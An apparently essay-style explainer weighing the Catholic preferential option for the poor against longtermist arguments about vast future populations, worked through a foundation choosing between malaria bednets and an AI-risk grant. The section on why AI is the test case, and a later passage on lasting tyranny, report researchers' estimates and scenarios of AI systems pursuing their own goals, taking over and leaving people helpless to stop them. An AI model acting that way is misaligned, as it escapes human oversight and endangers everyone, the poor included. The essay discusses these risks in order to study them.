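# The preferential option for the poor and the weight of vast future populations

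## What is the conflict between the option for the poor and concern for a vast future?

The preferential option for the poor is a principle of Christian, especially Catholic, ethics that puts the needs, standpoint and agency of poor people first in moral and social decisions, without excluding anyone else. Longtermism is the view in recent moral philosophy that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Followers of the option think people with money and influence should focus first on those who lack food, medicine or a voice today, while longtermists emphasize the far larger number of people who could live in the coming thousands or millions of years if humanity survives. The two conflict when resources are too scarce to serve both, most sharply over advanced artificial intelligence, which some of the researchers who build it think could cause human extinction.

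Suppose a Catholic foundation has $100,000 and must choose between two applicants. One is a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets where malaria is common. The other is a group that does research, policy work and advocacy to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. The philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* compares the two kinds of spending with figures from the longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. On those figures, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on preventing an AI takeover produces about one trillion additional lives. (The figures for asteroid deflection and pandemic preparedness are around 300,000 and 200 million.) The foundation can therefore save about 25 people from malaria or add an expected quadrillion lives. The quadrillion is calculated by multiplying a very small reduction in the probability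 of catastrophe by an enormous number of people, nearly all of whom would never exist if humanity died out.

Someone who holds to the option for the poor starts with the 25. They are at risk largely because they are poor, a few dollars' worth of netting would protect them, and their need gives them a claim on the foundation that a better-off applicant does not have. A longtermist replies that a person's life is worth the same whenever it is lived. Hupfer retells MacAskill's example of a hiker who drops a shard of glass on a path, leaves it there, and so harms whoever steps on it, even someone not yet born when the glass was dropped. If distance in time does not matter and the future could hold tens of trillions of people, protecting their chance to live looks more urgent than almost anything the foundation could do for people now.

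Each side gives some weight to the people the other puts first. Greaves and MacAskill treat bednets as the most effective way to save a current life by donation. On the Catholic side, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026), speaking at the Vatican in May, said that the most vulnerable must "be heard first" and that the earth's resources are for the needs of all, "including future generations". The two sides disagree about who should get the money when it cannot go to both groups, and about whether counting lives can settle that.

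A single grant of this size would hardly change the fortunes of the world's poor, but Hupfer worries that if every donor reasons as the longtermist does, resources will drift away from people in need, especially in low-income countries, with no natural stopping point. She calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection and compares it to a law that does not mention a minority but, over a decade, directs resources to the minority's better-off neighbours. Although nobody took anything from the minority, it is reasonable to think the law seriously harmed them. She thinks longtermists have no clear way to give present need priority without abandoning central parts of their theory.

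### The longtermist vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for instance through a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A famine that kills millions is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors can rebuild. Writers on the subject, including the philosopher Toby Ord, worry mainly about risks that people create, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI whose goals differ from human ones.

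The weaker form of longtermism ranks the long-term future as one key priority among others. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which holds that nothing about what people do now matters more than its effect on the far future. They defend this as a claim about both which outcomes are best and what people ought to do. A critic can accept the claim about outcomes and reject the one about duty, and much of Catholic ethics leaves room for this because it does not derive every duty from the best total outcome.

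Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rescuing 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives, the same as rescuing five people for certain. Someone who goes by expected value alone will be indifferent between the two, even though the gamble will almost certainly rescue nobody.

Aggregation means adding benefits or losses across people, so that enough small or unlikely ones can outweigh a large one. The total here depends on who is counted. The essay *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good* asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people now alive, or like saving 625 quadrillion, an estimate of how many people could ever be born, or even well over 10<sup>46</sup>, a figure that includes digital people. Suppose the foundation's $100,000 would lower the chance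 of extinction by one in a billion. If we count only the living, the AI grant saves 8 expected lives and the nets, which save 25, are the better buy. Counting all 625 quadrillion raises the AI grant's figure to 625 million. The whole difference comes from possible people, who will exist only if we choose one way, as opposed to future people, who will exist whatever we choose.

### Where the option for the poor comes from, and what authority it has

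Catholic social teaching is what popes, councils and bishops have taught about society and the economy. Historians usually date it from 1891, when Pope Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) describes it as the Church's long practice of applying moral principles to society, the economy and politics, with human dignity and the common good as central concerns.

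Liberation theology arose in Latin America in the 1960s and interprets Christian faith from the perspective of the poor and oppressed. The Peruvian priest Gustavo Gutiérrez wrote the movement's best-known book, *A Theology of Liberation*, in 1971. The phrase "preferential option for the poor" developed in this setting, and popes later used it in their own teaching, even though the Vatican's doctrinal office sharply criticized some liberation theologians in 1984 for ideas they had borrowed from Marxism.

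That history matters because church texts are not all equally binding on Catholics, and a quotation about the poor can come from a text at any level of authority.

- **A council text** ranks highest. The world's bishops, meeting with the pope, approve it together, as they did with *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 constitution on the Church in the modern world.
- **An encyclical** is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. Catholics owe such teaching what the same council called a religious submission of mind and will, even where the pope does not claim to speak infallibly.
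- **An apostolic exhortation** also comes from the pope, who uses it more to encourage and apply than to define, so theologians tend to give it somewhat less weight. Leo XIV (2025) issued one on love for the poor, *Dilexi te*, and in it calls the preferential choice for the poor "a source of extraordinary renewal both for the Church and for society".
- **A bishops' letter** has authority in the bishops' own territory. It often mixes principles with judgments about policy, and the US bishops said openly in their 1986 letter on the economy that Catholics could disagree with the latter.
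- **A theologian's book** has no official standing and persuades only as far as its arguments do.

The ranking is rough, because the council also told Catholics to consider how often and in what manner a pope repeats a teaching. A passing remark on policy in an encyclical may therefore carry less weight than a principle that several popes have restated in lower-ranking documents. John Paul II put the option for the poor into an encyclical in 1987, and his successors have kept returning to it, so a Catholic trustee can't set it aside as one school's opinion. Exactly what it requires of a grant-maker is much less settled, and most of the guidance on that question comes from theologians' books.

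### Why AI is the test case now

For most existential risks, the estimated probability over the next decade is tiny, and the case for acting depends heavily on the size of the future. With AI, some insiders now give odds that would be alarming however one weighs the future. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, opened his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and that people who want to stop them are as helpless as a private citizen against the US military, as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the risk of takeover in the coming year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next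 year at about 10%*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He also said that current models pose little risk and that he fears a later superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. These are personal judgments, and they measure different things, since a takeover could leave people alive. But they are not wildly out of line with the field. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. At odds anywhere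 near these, AI also endangers the poor people whom bednets protect today.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Religion News Service's account emphasizes inequality, concentrated power, labor, and what Leo calls a new face of colonialism. Leo also defends prudence, rigorous evaluation and "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", which many people in AI-risk work would welcome. But Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, finds no discussion of existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence and regards this as the encyclical's worst flaw. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) makes a similar complaint and points out that *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican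 note of January 2025, had discussed catastrophic risk. A note from Vatican offices ranks below an encyclical, so Catholics have more authoritative recent teaching on what AI may do to the poor than on whether it may end the human race.

### Three possible answers

Very little published work directly addresses how the option for the poor bears on the argument from future numbers. Hupfer argues from secular premises about people in need. Jakub Synowiec's *Longtermizm a moralne zobowiązania wobec biednych* (2023) appeared in a Redemptorist journal but relies on the secular utilitarianism of Peter Singer. It concludes that a consistent follower of Singer who adopts strong longtermism must let duties to future people cancel duties to the living, including those in extreme poverty. It leaves open whether a Catholic has any reason to accept that conclusion. *A theologian's response to anthropogenic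 existential risk*, by a Catholic priest and doctoral student at Durham, makes a scriptural case for protecting humanity's future. It explains why Christians should care about descendants at all, but does not weigh them against the poor.

The closest Catholic parallel concerns climate. In *Catholic Social Thought’s Order of Charity and Balancing Clashing Sustainable Development Goals*, Albino Barrera asks what to do when poverty relief and emissions cuts compete for money. He ranks obligations to the marginalized above obligations to future generations and to the earth, partly because the option for the poor makes the duty to help proportional to need. A reply, *Revisiting Trade-Offs*, objects that he treats the two goals as too separate, since well-designed climate policy can also protect the poor directly. Barrera's ranking would seem to favor the nets. But it may not carry over to AI,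 because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the marginalized too and end any chance of helping them later.

The foundation's trustees could read the option in three ways. One reading is that it excludes the argument from numbers. In that case, the quadrillion does not count against 25 people whose basic needs are unmet, and neither would any larger number. The trustees could still fund AI-risk work, but only if a quite different argument supported it.

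The option might instead limit only the reasons that the trustees may give. They could consider the future, but they could not pass over the poor only because future people outnumber them. Their justification would have to include the people who lose the nets, for example by citing the danger AI poses to them. On this reading, the AI group might receive as much money as a longtermist would give it.

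The remaining possibility is that the option changes how much AI-risk work the foundation should fund. The trustees would accept the longtermist's calculation but count each benefit to a poor person at some multiple of the same benefit to anyone else. This reading is the easiest to state but perhaps the hardest to make effective. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the AI grant beats the nets by forty trillion to one, so counting the poor even a thousand times over would not change where the money goes. If the trustees count only people now alive, and the grant lowers the risk by one in a billion, the nets win even without extra weight for the poor.

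## What does the preferential option for the poor require?

The bishops and popes who developed the option for the poor used the phrase for rather different demands. They wrote about how priests should live, how a government should judge its budget, who has a right to the earth's goods, and what comfortable people can learn from destitute ones, but none of them put a number on the preference. A trustee who wants to know what the principle requires of a grant-maker therefore has to look at what each of them was trying to settle.

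### From Medellín to Leo XIV

In 1968 the Catholic bishops of Latin America met at Medellín, in Colombia, to apply the Second Vatican Council to their continent. In *Latin American Liberation Theology*, Sung describes the military dictatorships of the time, the example of the Cuban revolution, and peasants crowding into city slums where they found neither work nor public assistance. Defenders of the prevailing economic model argued that wealth had to grow in a few hands before anyone could distribute it. Sung traces liberation theology to moral outrage at all this. He quotes Hugo Assmann, one of the movement's founders, who wrote in the 1970s that much theology looked cynical beside 30 million deaths a year from hunger and malnutrition.

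*Poverty of the Church* (1968), one of the conference's documents, begins with complaints against the Latin American bishops and their clergy. People said that the clergy were rich and sided with the rich, and they could point to luxurious cars and to rectories better than the neighbors' houses. The bishops answered that many parishes were extremely poor, but they conceded that they and their priests had a security that most of their people lacked. They then called for a distribution of money and clergy that "effectively gives preference to the poorest and most needy sectors". They wanted to replace the system of fees tied to the sacraments, and they hoped that religious communities would share "not only superfluities, but also necessities". The phrase "preferential option" does not occur in the document. The bishops adopted a rule for spending an institution's own resources, which puts them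 closer to the foundation's trustees than most later writers on the subject are.

The bishops at Medellín, whom Gutiérrez advised, distinguished three meanings of poverty, much as he does in *A Theology of Liberation*. Material poverty, the lack of what people need to live with dignity, is an evil and usually a result of injustice. Spiritual poverty is openness to God and detachment from possessions, which every Christian should want. Voluntary poverty is sharing the condition of the poor out of love and in protest against that condition. This distinction let Gutiérrez praise spiritual poverty without telling hungry people that hunger was good for them. He also saw a protest in the Bible's words for the poor, such as "indigent" and "bent over". In a passage that Sung quotes, he writes that these words "are not limited to description; they take a stand".

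The Boston College ethicist Stephen Pope (1993), in *Proper and Improper Partiality and the Preferential Option for the Poor*, dates the phrase's first formal endorsement to 1979, eleven years after Medellín, when the Latin American bishops held their next conference at Puebla in Mexico. The bishops said that the poor deserve preferential attention "whatever may be the moral or personal situation in which they find themselves". In a 1984 speech to cardinals, John Paul II traced the idea back past Medellín to a passage of the Second Vatican Council about recognizing Christ in the poor. He probably had a reason for doing so that year, since the authority of a principle that came from the council would not depend on liberation theology.

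A few months earlier Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, had issued an instruction accusing some liberation theologians of confusing the poor of the Bible with Marx's proletariat. He wrote that his criticisms gave nobody an excuse for indifference to misery. In a second, more constructive instruction in 1986, he endorsed a love of preference for the poor that excludes no one, and objected only to describing it in ideological terms that would make it partisan. Within weeks John Paul II told the bishops of Brazil that liberation theology could be useful and even necessary, provided it kept to the Church's earlier teaching.

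The United States bishops applied the principle to a rich country that November, in *Economic Justice for All*. They said the poor have the most urgent economic claim on the nation's conscience, and ranked the basic needs of the poor above luxury goods, unnecessary weapons and profits that don't serve the common good. A year later John Paul II described the option in *Sollicitudo rei socialis*, his encyclical on development, as a "special form of primacy in the exercise of Christian charity". Ratzinger, by then Pope Benedict XVI, told the Latin American bishops at Aparecida, Brazil, in 2007 that the option is implicit in belief in a God who became poor. Francis devoted some thirty paragraphs of his 2013 exhortation *Evangelii gaudium* to the poor, and presented the option as a theological matter before a political or sociological one. Leo XIV, a missionary in Peru for many years, took over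 a draft that Francis had left and published it as *Dilexi te*.

### Who counts as poor?

Leo defines poverty broadly. He includes people who lack the material means to live, people on the margins of society who cannot make themselves heard, and people without rights, space or freedom, as well as moral, spiritual and cultural poverty and personal or social weakness. Even material poverty is partly relative. He quotes a 1984 European Community document that counts people as poor when their resources exclude them from the minimum acceptable way of life in their own country. He also agrees with Francis that poverty has to be measured against the opportunities of the period, so a home without electricity is a sign of poverty now but was not in earlier times. But he thinks the immense differences between countries still matter, and he is particularly concerned about people without food and water.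 By this definition, a family in Milan that runs out of money before the end of the month and a family in Malawi that cannot afford a bednet are both poor, but the family in Malawi is in the more serious condition.

CAPP-USA, the American affiliate of a Vatican foundation for Catholic social teaching, applies the option even more broadly. In *Preferential Option for the Poor*, it holds that material poverty, moral poverty (slavery to vice) and spiritual poverty (rejection of God) all deserve a preferential option. It also holds that material lack is not the key problem in impoverished American towns and inner cities, and puts more emphasis there on crime, drugs, poor schools and broken families.

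CAPP-USA supports its broad definition of poverty with papal quotations, but the definition makes it hard to decide whom to help first. If moral and spiritual poverty give the same claim as hunger, a dissolute millionaire has the same claim as a starving child, and a preference that covers nearly everyone is no longer a preference. This is less of a problem when the decision is about money. CAPP-USA itself accepts that different kinds of poverty need different remedies, and a grant does little for someone who lacks only faith. Trustees can therefore accept the broad definition and still give priority to people who lack food, medicine or a voice. Liberation theologians reach that priority more directly. Sung starts with people whose exclusion from the market threatens them with death, arguing that a person must be alive, with basic needs met, before living with dignity in any other respect.

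Stephen Pope takes a middle course by making need the criterion. Need includes poverty, vulnerability, powerlessness and marginality, so it covers the tax collectors of the Gospels, who were outcasts though not always short of money. A child in a poor village where malaria is common qualifies on any of these definitions. The definitions leave open whether someone not yet born could qualify.

### When is a preference fair?

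Leo writes that the "preference" "never indicates exclusivity or discrimination towards other groups". Nearly all defenders of the option say something similar, but Stephen Pope thinks this caveat settles less than they suppose. A teacher who marks every pupil's work, but marks her friends' children more generously, excludes nobody and is still unfair. Pope thought the option's defenders needed to explain what kind of partiality they wanted, and he was surprised that none had done so at any length.

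Pope looks for improper partiality in what people believe, how they distribute benefits, and what they say about God. Partiality in belief is improper when someone distorts the facts to suit an ideology, as when a scientist ignores results that contradict her hypothesis. Partiality in distributing benefits is improper when someone treats a person's worth as depending on social class. Pope agrees with Thomas Aquinas that a judge may not favor a poor man in a lawsuit any more than a rich one. In religion, it is improper to say that God arbitrarily loves one class of people more than another.

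The proper kind depends on a distinction between love and care, which Pope takes from Aquinas and the philosopher Jules Toner. Care is the form love takes in response to someone's need. In Aquinas's example, a master spends more on medicine for a sick servant than on his healthy son. He doesn't love the servant more, but restoring the servant to basic well-being costs more than keeping the son healthy. Equal love therefore produces unequal care, and buying both the same amount of medicine would be unfair. Pope concludes that justice requires concern in proportion to need. Other things being equal, the needs of the poor come first because the poor are less able to provide for themselves.

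Pope therefore disagrees with Gutiérrez, though they want much the same conduct. Gutiérrez wrote that God prefers the poor simply because they are poor, and that the preference defies human logic. Pope answers that it defies only one theory of justice, in which people get what they have earned by talent or virtue, and that it is quite reasonable once need counts as well as merit. He also fears that calling the preference a mystery suggests that helping the poor is right only because God commands it, so that God could as easily have commanded care for the rich. Pope has the better argument, at least for anyone who wants to apply the principle, because a trustee choosing between two applicants who both claim to serve the poor can look at need, but would have no such guide if the preference were simply a mystery.

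He proposes that partiality is justified when it helps bring excluded people into the life of the whole community. He cites, as partial support, a study by Samuel and Pearl Oliner of people who rescued Jews from the Nazis. Rescuers and non-rescuers both felt similar to the poor, but the rescuers were unusual in also feeling similar to the rich. The Oliners concluded that a sense of common humanity moved the rescuers more than identification with the weak. The study is about what motivates people in an extreme situation, so it can't show what anyone owes to the poor, but it does count against the suspicion that concern for all dilutes concern for those in danger.

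Pope also sets limits on the option, which does not cancel Christians' special duties to family and friends. He thinks every Christian must treat concern for the poor as a significant commitment, but he denies that it is the overriding priority some of its advocates make it. He wants to ground the option in the common good, which in Catholic thought means the good of each member of the community, not a total that one could raise by sacrificing some members to others. A longtermist will notice how much depends on "other things being equal", since there are far more people on one side of the foundation's choice than on the other.

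### Do Rome and the liberation theologians mean the same thing?

The sharpest accusation against liberation theologians in the 1980s was that they had turned the option into class war and treated the rich as enemies to defeat rather than neighbors to love. Some of their language invited this. The theologian Gregory Baum wrote that in a conflict between rich and poor the Gospel demands that one side with the oppressed, which sounds like choosing a side before examining the dispute. But Pope finds the accusation misplaced against Gutiérrez, who affirmed that God loves everyone equally. Gutiérrez's view of enemies is close to that of Aquinas, who held that we should love them as human beings, not as enemies.

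The deeper dispute is over what causes poverty. Sung divides people outraged by hunger into those who blame faults in the economic system that reform could correct and those who think hunger follows from the logic of the system itself. He says liberation theology has always belonged to the second group. CAPP-USA takes nearly the opposite view. It treats the crisis as more ethical and cultural than economic, and quotes John Paul II's warning that a state which takes over all assistance wastes human energy and multiplies bureaucracy. Leo's position is between these two. He repeats Francis's phrase about the "dictatorship of an economy that kills" and calls structures of injustice sinful, but he asks for better policies, with help from science and technology, rather than a different economic system.

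A third disagreement concerned knowledge. Many liberation theologians claimed a "hermeneutical privilege" for the poor, meaning that poor people are better placed than others to understand the Gospel and the society around them. Pope noted in 1993 that mainstream papal teaching did not accept the phrase. Leo doesn't use it in *Dilexi te* either, but he comes close to the idea when he writes that the experience of poverty enables people to recognize aspects of reality that others cannot see.

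He also quotes Ratzinger's 1984 instruction, a Vatican document that was "not initially well received by everyone". In the quoted passage, Ratzinger asks the defenders of orthodoxy to prove their faith by serving the poor and oppressed. Rome and the liberation theologians now agree fairly closely about whose needs come first, but they still disagree, mainly about why people are poor.

That quarrel matters to the foundation. Leo follows Francis in calling welfare projects "merely provisional responses" to urgent needs, and wants Christians to attack the structural causes of poverty. A liberation theologian on the board would ask why so many families still depend on foreign donors for bednets decades after cheap nets became available. She might turn down both applicants and fund a farmworkers' union or a campaign for public clinics. The option for the poor doesn't automatically favor the charity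 that saves the most lives per dollar, and anyone who treats bednets as its natural expression has already partly accepted the longtermist's way of comparing grants.

### Five readings of the principle

The texts contain at least five separate demands. These often require the same actions in practice, which may be why so few writers distinguish them, but a foundation could satisfy one and fail another.

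Poor people may have the first claim on resources simply because their need is the most urgent. The Second Vatican Council supports this in a passage of *Gaudium et spes* that Leo quotes at length. The Council taught that God meant the earth's goods for everyone, that everyone has a right to enough for themselves and their family, and that a person in extreme necessity may take what they need from the riches of others. Paul VI added in 1967 that nobody may keep a surplus for purely private use while others lack bare necessities. On this view, when the foundation buys nets, it gives the villagers something they already had a claim to, rather than doing them a favor. In a passage of *Sollicitudo rei socialis* that CAPP-USA reproduces, John Paul II likewise applied the option to "the logical decisions to be made concerning the ownership and use of goods".

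**Extra weight for benefits to the poor.** Suppose that one treatment would give a poor woman ten more years of life and another would give a well-off man fifteen. If every year counts the same, the foundation should pay for his. If each of her years counts double, her ten count as twenty, and it should pay for hers. Philosophers call this extra weighting prioritarianism. It gives a poor person's benefit more weight even when a well-off person's benefit is the same size, so it goes beyond the familiar point that a dollar does more good for someone who has few of them.

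Some church language fits the view that a benefit to the poor counts for more than the same benefit to someone better off. In 1891 Leo XIII wrote that the poor have "a claim to special consideration" when governments defend people's rights, and Stephen Pope's formula, that concern should be in proportion to need, could almost be a rule for how much weight each person's benefit gets. But his best example, a story from Aquinas, counts against this view. A master buys medicine for his servant because the servant is sick. If the master's son caught the same illness, nothing in the story suggests that the servant's recovery would matter more than the son's. The servant's greater need already explains why the master buys the medicine.

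**The option requires judging from the standpoint of the poor.** Gutiérrez wanted Christians to reread history "from the side of the poor", partly because he thought people's position in society affects what they notice and what they excuse. Leo writes that "reality is best viewed from the sidelines" and that the poor have insights which the Church and humanity need. The idea now also appears in *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, whose fifth chapter has a section headed "Adopting the perspective of victims". As an encyclical, it ranks above *Dilexi te*.

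Stephen Pope is sympathetic to this claim but limits it. He says that the poor have no single viewpoint, because they disagree with one another, and that their experience gives them no special knowledge of technical questions. He mentions debt conversion, a method of easing poor countries' foreign debts. People don't learn from being poor whether it works, but they do learn how debt policies have harmed the poor, and he thinks economists should give that harm more weight than they do. The same seems to apply to AI. A mother who has nursed children through malaria can tell the trustees things about nets, clinics and broken promises that they won't find in a cost-effectiveness estimate, but she is no better placed than they are to say how likely an AI takeover is. Considering the grants from her standpoint can bring neglected facts to light, but it doesn't determine which of the two should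 rank higher.

The preferential option for the poor requires people to judge decisions by their effects on the poor. The US bishops put this most clearly when they asked Americans to judge economic decisions by what they do for the poor, what they do to the poor, and what they enable the poor to do for themselves. This test is useful because it applies to any decision, including a grant whose main purpose has nothing to do with poverty. An AI group that lobbied for safety rules under which only rich countries could use medical AI would have to justify excluding poor countries, however much its work reduced the risk of extinction.

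The result depends, though, on how the foundation would otherwise have spent the $100,000. Giving it to the AI group instead of buying nets would mean about 25 more deaths in poor countries, but the poor would lose nothing if the money would otherwise have paid for a new boardroom. The bishops also ask what a decision does "for" the poor, which suggests that they would not accept the boardroom comparison as an excuse, since a foundation that never considers helping the poor fails this part of the test even if its grants do no harm. But they gave no figure for how much help is enough.

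**The option gives the poor a right to take part in decisions.** The Medellín bishops wanted solidarity with the struggles of the poor, although they also spoke of teaching the poor man "to help himself", which sounds paternalistic today. Later authors went further. The US bishops, as quoted by Pope, say the option's "prime purpose" is to enable the poor "to become active participants in the life of society". Leo titles a section "The poor as subjects" and shares Francis's objection to social policies that are for the poor but "never with the poor and never of the poor".

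It is less clear that this amounts to a right to decide. The right Leo mentions in that section is the right of marginalized communities to live the Christian faith in keeping with their own culture. Elsewhere he says that institutions should include popular movements and that politicians must listen to them. That is much more than token consultation, but he doesn't say that anyone should have a vote on a private foundation's budget. The demand can also conflict with urgent need. If the trustees ask a village what it wants, the village may choose a road, and some of its children may then die because they lack bed nets. Someone who thinks the poor have a claim to decide will build the road, while someone who thinks they have only a claim to have their needs met will regret the village's choice.

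### Which reading do the texts support best?

The claim from urgent need has the firmest support, since it appears in a council constitution and popes have repeated it for sixty years. It also gives the reason for the other demands. The test of impact would be arbitrary unless the poor already had some claim on the person applying it, and Pope's defense of the option against the charge of favoritism works only because it puts need first.

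Participation is nearly as secure and has grown steadily stronger. At Medellín it was mostly a matter of closeness and respect, for the US bishops it was the purpose of the whole principle, and Leo treats it as a condition of healthy democracy. The standpoint reading has gained the most acceptance since 1993, when one could still call it a specialty of liberation theology, although the popes have not adopted the stronger claims that some theologians made for it. The impact test is perhaps the most useful to someone considering a grant application, because it mostly turns the claim from need into a question one can ask about a particular decision, but its clearest wording comes only from a national bishops' conference.

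The view that the option gives extra weight to benefits for the poor has the least support. Bishops and popes write of primacy, preference and special consideration, and none of these words implies multiplying a poor person's benefit by two or by fifty and then adding it to everyone else's. Someone who insists on calculating may still find a multiplier the most convenient way to give the option some effect, but it would be their own translation of the principle, and the number would not come from the texts.

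Even the strongest reading does not show the foundation's trustees how to choose between nets and a rival grant that is also a matter of life and death. The council and Paul VI defend the claim of people in extreme need against wealth that others could do without. The US bishops defend it against luxuries, useless profits and needless weapons. These comparisons give the trustees excellent reason to buy nets before spending money on redecorating, but they do not cover a choice between two urgent needs.

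## How can people who may never exist outweigh people who are poor now?

Longtermists think preventing extinction is an urgent need too, and a far larger one than the need for bednets, because of all the people who would otherwise never live. Their argument rests on five claims: the future could hold a very large number of people; their welfare counts as much as anyone else's; extinction would prevent their lives, which would be a loss; people today can make extinction slightly less likely; and when one option has far more expected value than another, we should choose it. Someone who accepts all five will find it hard to justify spending money on bednets that could go to preventing extinction.

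Suppose, purely for illustration, that the foundation now has $10 million to give. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on nets could save a life, a figure that the philosopher David Thorstad uses in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). At that price, the nets save about 2,000 people. (The earlier figure of 25 lives for $100,000 used GiveWell's 2020 estimate of $4,000 per life.) The AI group would use the same $10 million to lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion. *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener 2021) describes a future in which ten billion people at a time live 100-year lives for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>17</sup> future people. One ten-billionth of that is ten million, so the AI grant is worth ten million expected lives, 5,000 times as many as the nets.

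The AI grant will almost certainly achieve nothing, because the chance that it changes whether humanity survives is one in ten billion. If it achieves nothing, 2,000 people whom the nets would have saved will have died of malaria.

### How large could the future be?

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made an early and influential calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He imagined a civilization that settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that the supercluster contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that ten billion people could live around each. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can run conscious minds, the loss rises to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

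Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total welfare should put safety before speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying technology by a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Applied to AI, his reasoning favors the people trying to prevent a catastrophe over the companies that promise to bring the good future sooner.

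In a 2013 paper that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom made the same point without assuming space travel or digital minds. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, each lasting a century. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill consider a wider range of futures, taken from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, around 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come. If it fills the Milky Way, the number is 10<sup>36</sup>, even without digital minds. When numbers are this far apart, the largest dominates the average. A 0.01 percent chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected people, and how the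 rest of the probability is divided hardly matters. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate, which they consider conservative. For readers who distrust speculation about space, they repeat their calculations with 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>. Riedener's 10<sup>17</sup> is nearer the cautious end of the range.

### Do their lives count, and is it a loss if they never live?

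The argument works only if a life in the distant future counts as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount on future welfare would defeat it. Suppose the trustees discount welfare by 1 percent for each year until it occurs. A life a thousand years from now then counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Riedener's 10<sup>17</sup> people are equivalent to ten billion, and the AI grant is worth one expected life. Few philosophers accept such a discount, because it treats people as less important just because they live later. Economists are more divided. In one survey of economists who specialize in discounting, 38 percent favored a rate of zero.

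It is harder to show that extinction would be a loss to people who never come to exist. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and extinction leaves no future people to be worse off. In 2003, Bostrom thought that on one version of this view, extinction belongs "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, because the harm is to people who already exist, whose lives it cuts short.

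Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not cause extinction. An authoritarian leader whose country was the first to build a superintelligence could use it to defeat every rival, then hand power to an AI that shared his goals, which might rule for as long as civilization lasted. A vast population would exist with or without such a regime, but the regime could determine whether they lived well or badly. Most person-affecting views leave room for concern about that. The reply supports grants for work against permanent tyranny, but not the grant in the example, whose whole benefit comes from preventing extinction.

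### How much risk can money remove?

Most actions make little predictable difference after a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity will not evolve again. They think survival is persistent too, so an action that slightly raises the chance of survival can matter for as long as humanity might last.

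They compare three ways of protecting the future with the 0.025 lives that $100 saves when spent on nets. Their figures for asteroids are fairly solid. The chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million, and finding nearly all of those still undetected would cost at most $1.2 billion.

For AI they have to guess. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, while the experts they cite tend to say 1 to 10 percent. They also suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for $100. With 10<sup>24</sup> people to come, that gives the trillion lives per $100 that Hupfer quotes. At the same rate, the foundation's $10 million would reduce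 the risk by one in ten million, a thousand times more than the running example assumes.

If only 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, the nets beat asteroid detection, where $100 produces 0.00003 expected lives, and pandemic preparedness, where it produces 0.02. But $100 spent on AI-risk work still produces 100 expected lives. So on the most cautious view of the future, only AI-risk work beats the nets, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" that it is cost-effective. The insiders' odds of an AI takeover make 0.1 percent look low, but they aren't evidence that a billion dollars would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred.

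Greaves and MacAskill also work out what someone would have to believe for the nets to do more good. If there are only 10<sup>14</sup> people to come, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 percent of that chance, then $100 of AI-risk work saves 0.001 lives. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but grant that this is contentious. Some people doubt that anyone can judge such things. They suggest that would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages might have overlooked science and tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on the best assessment available to them, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to do harm as good.

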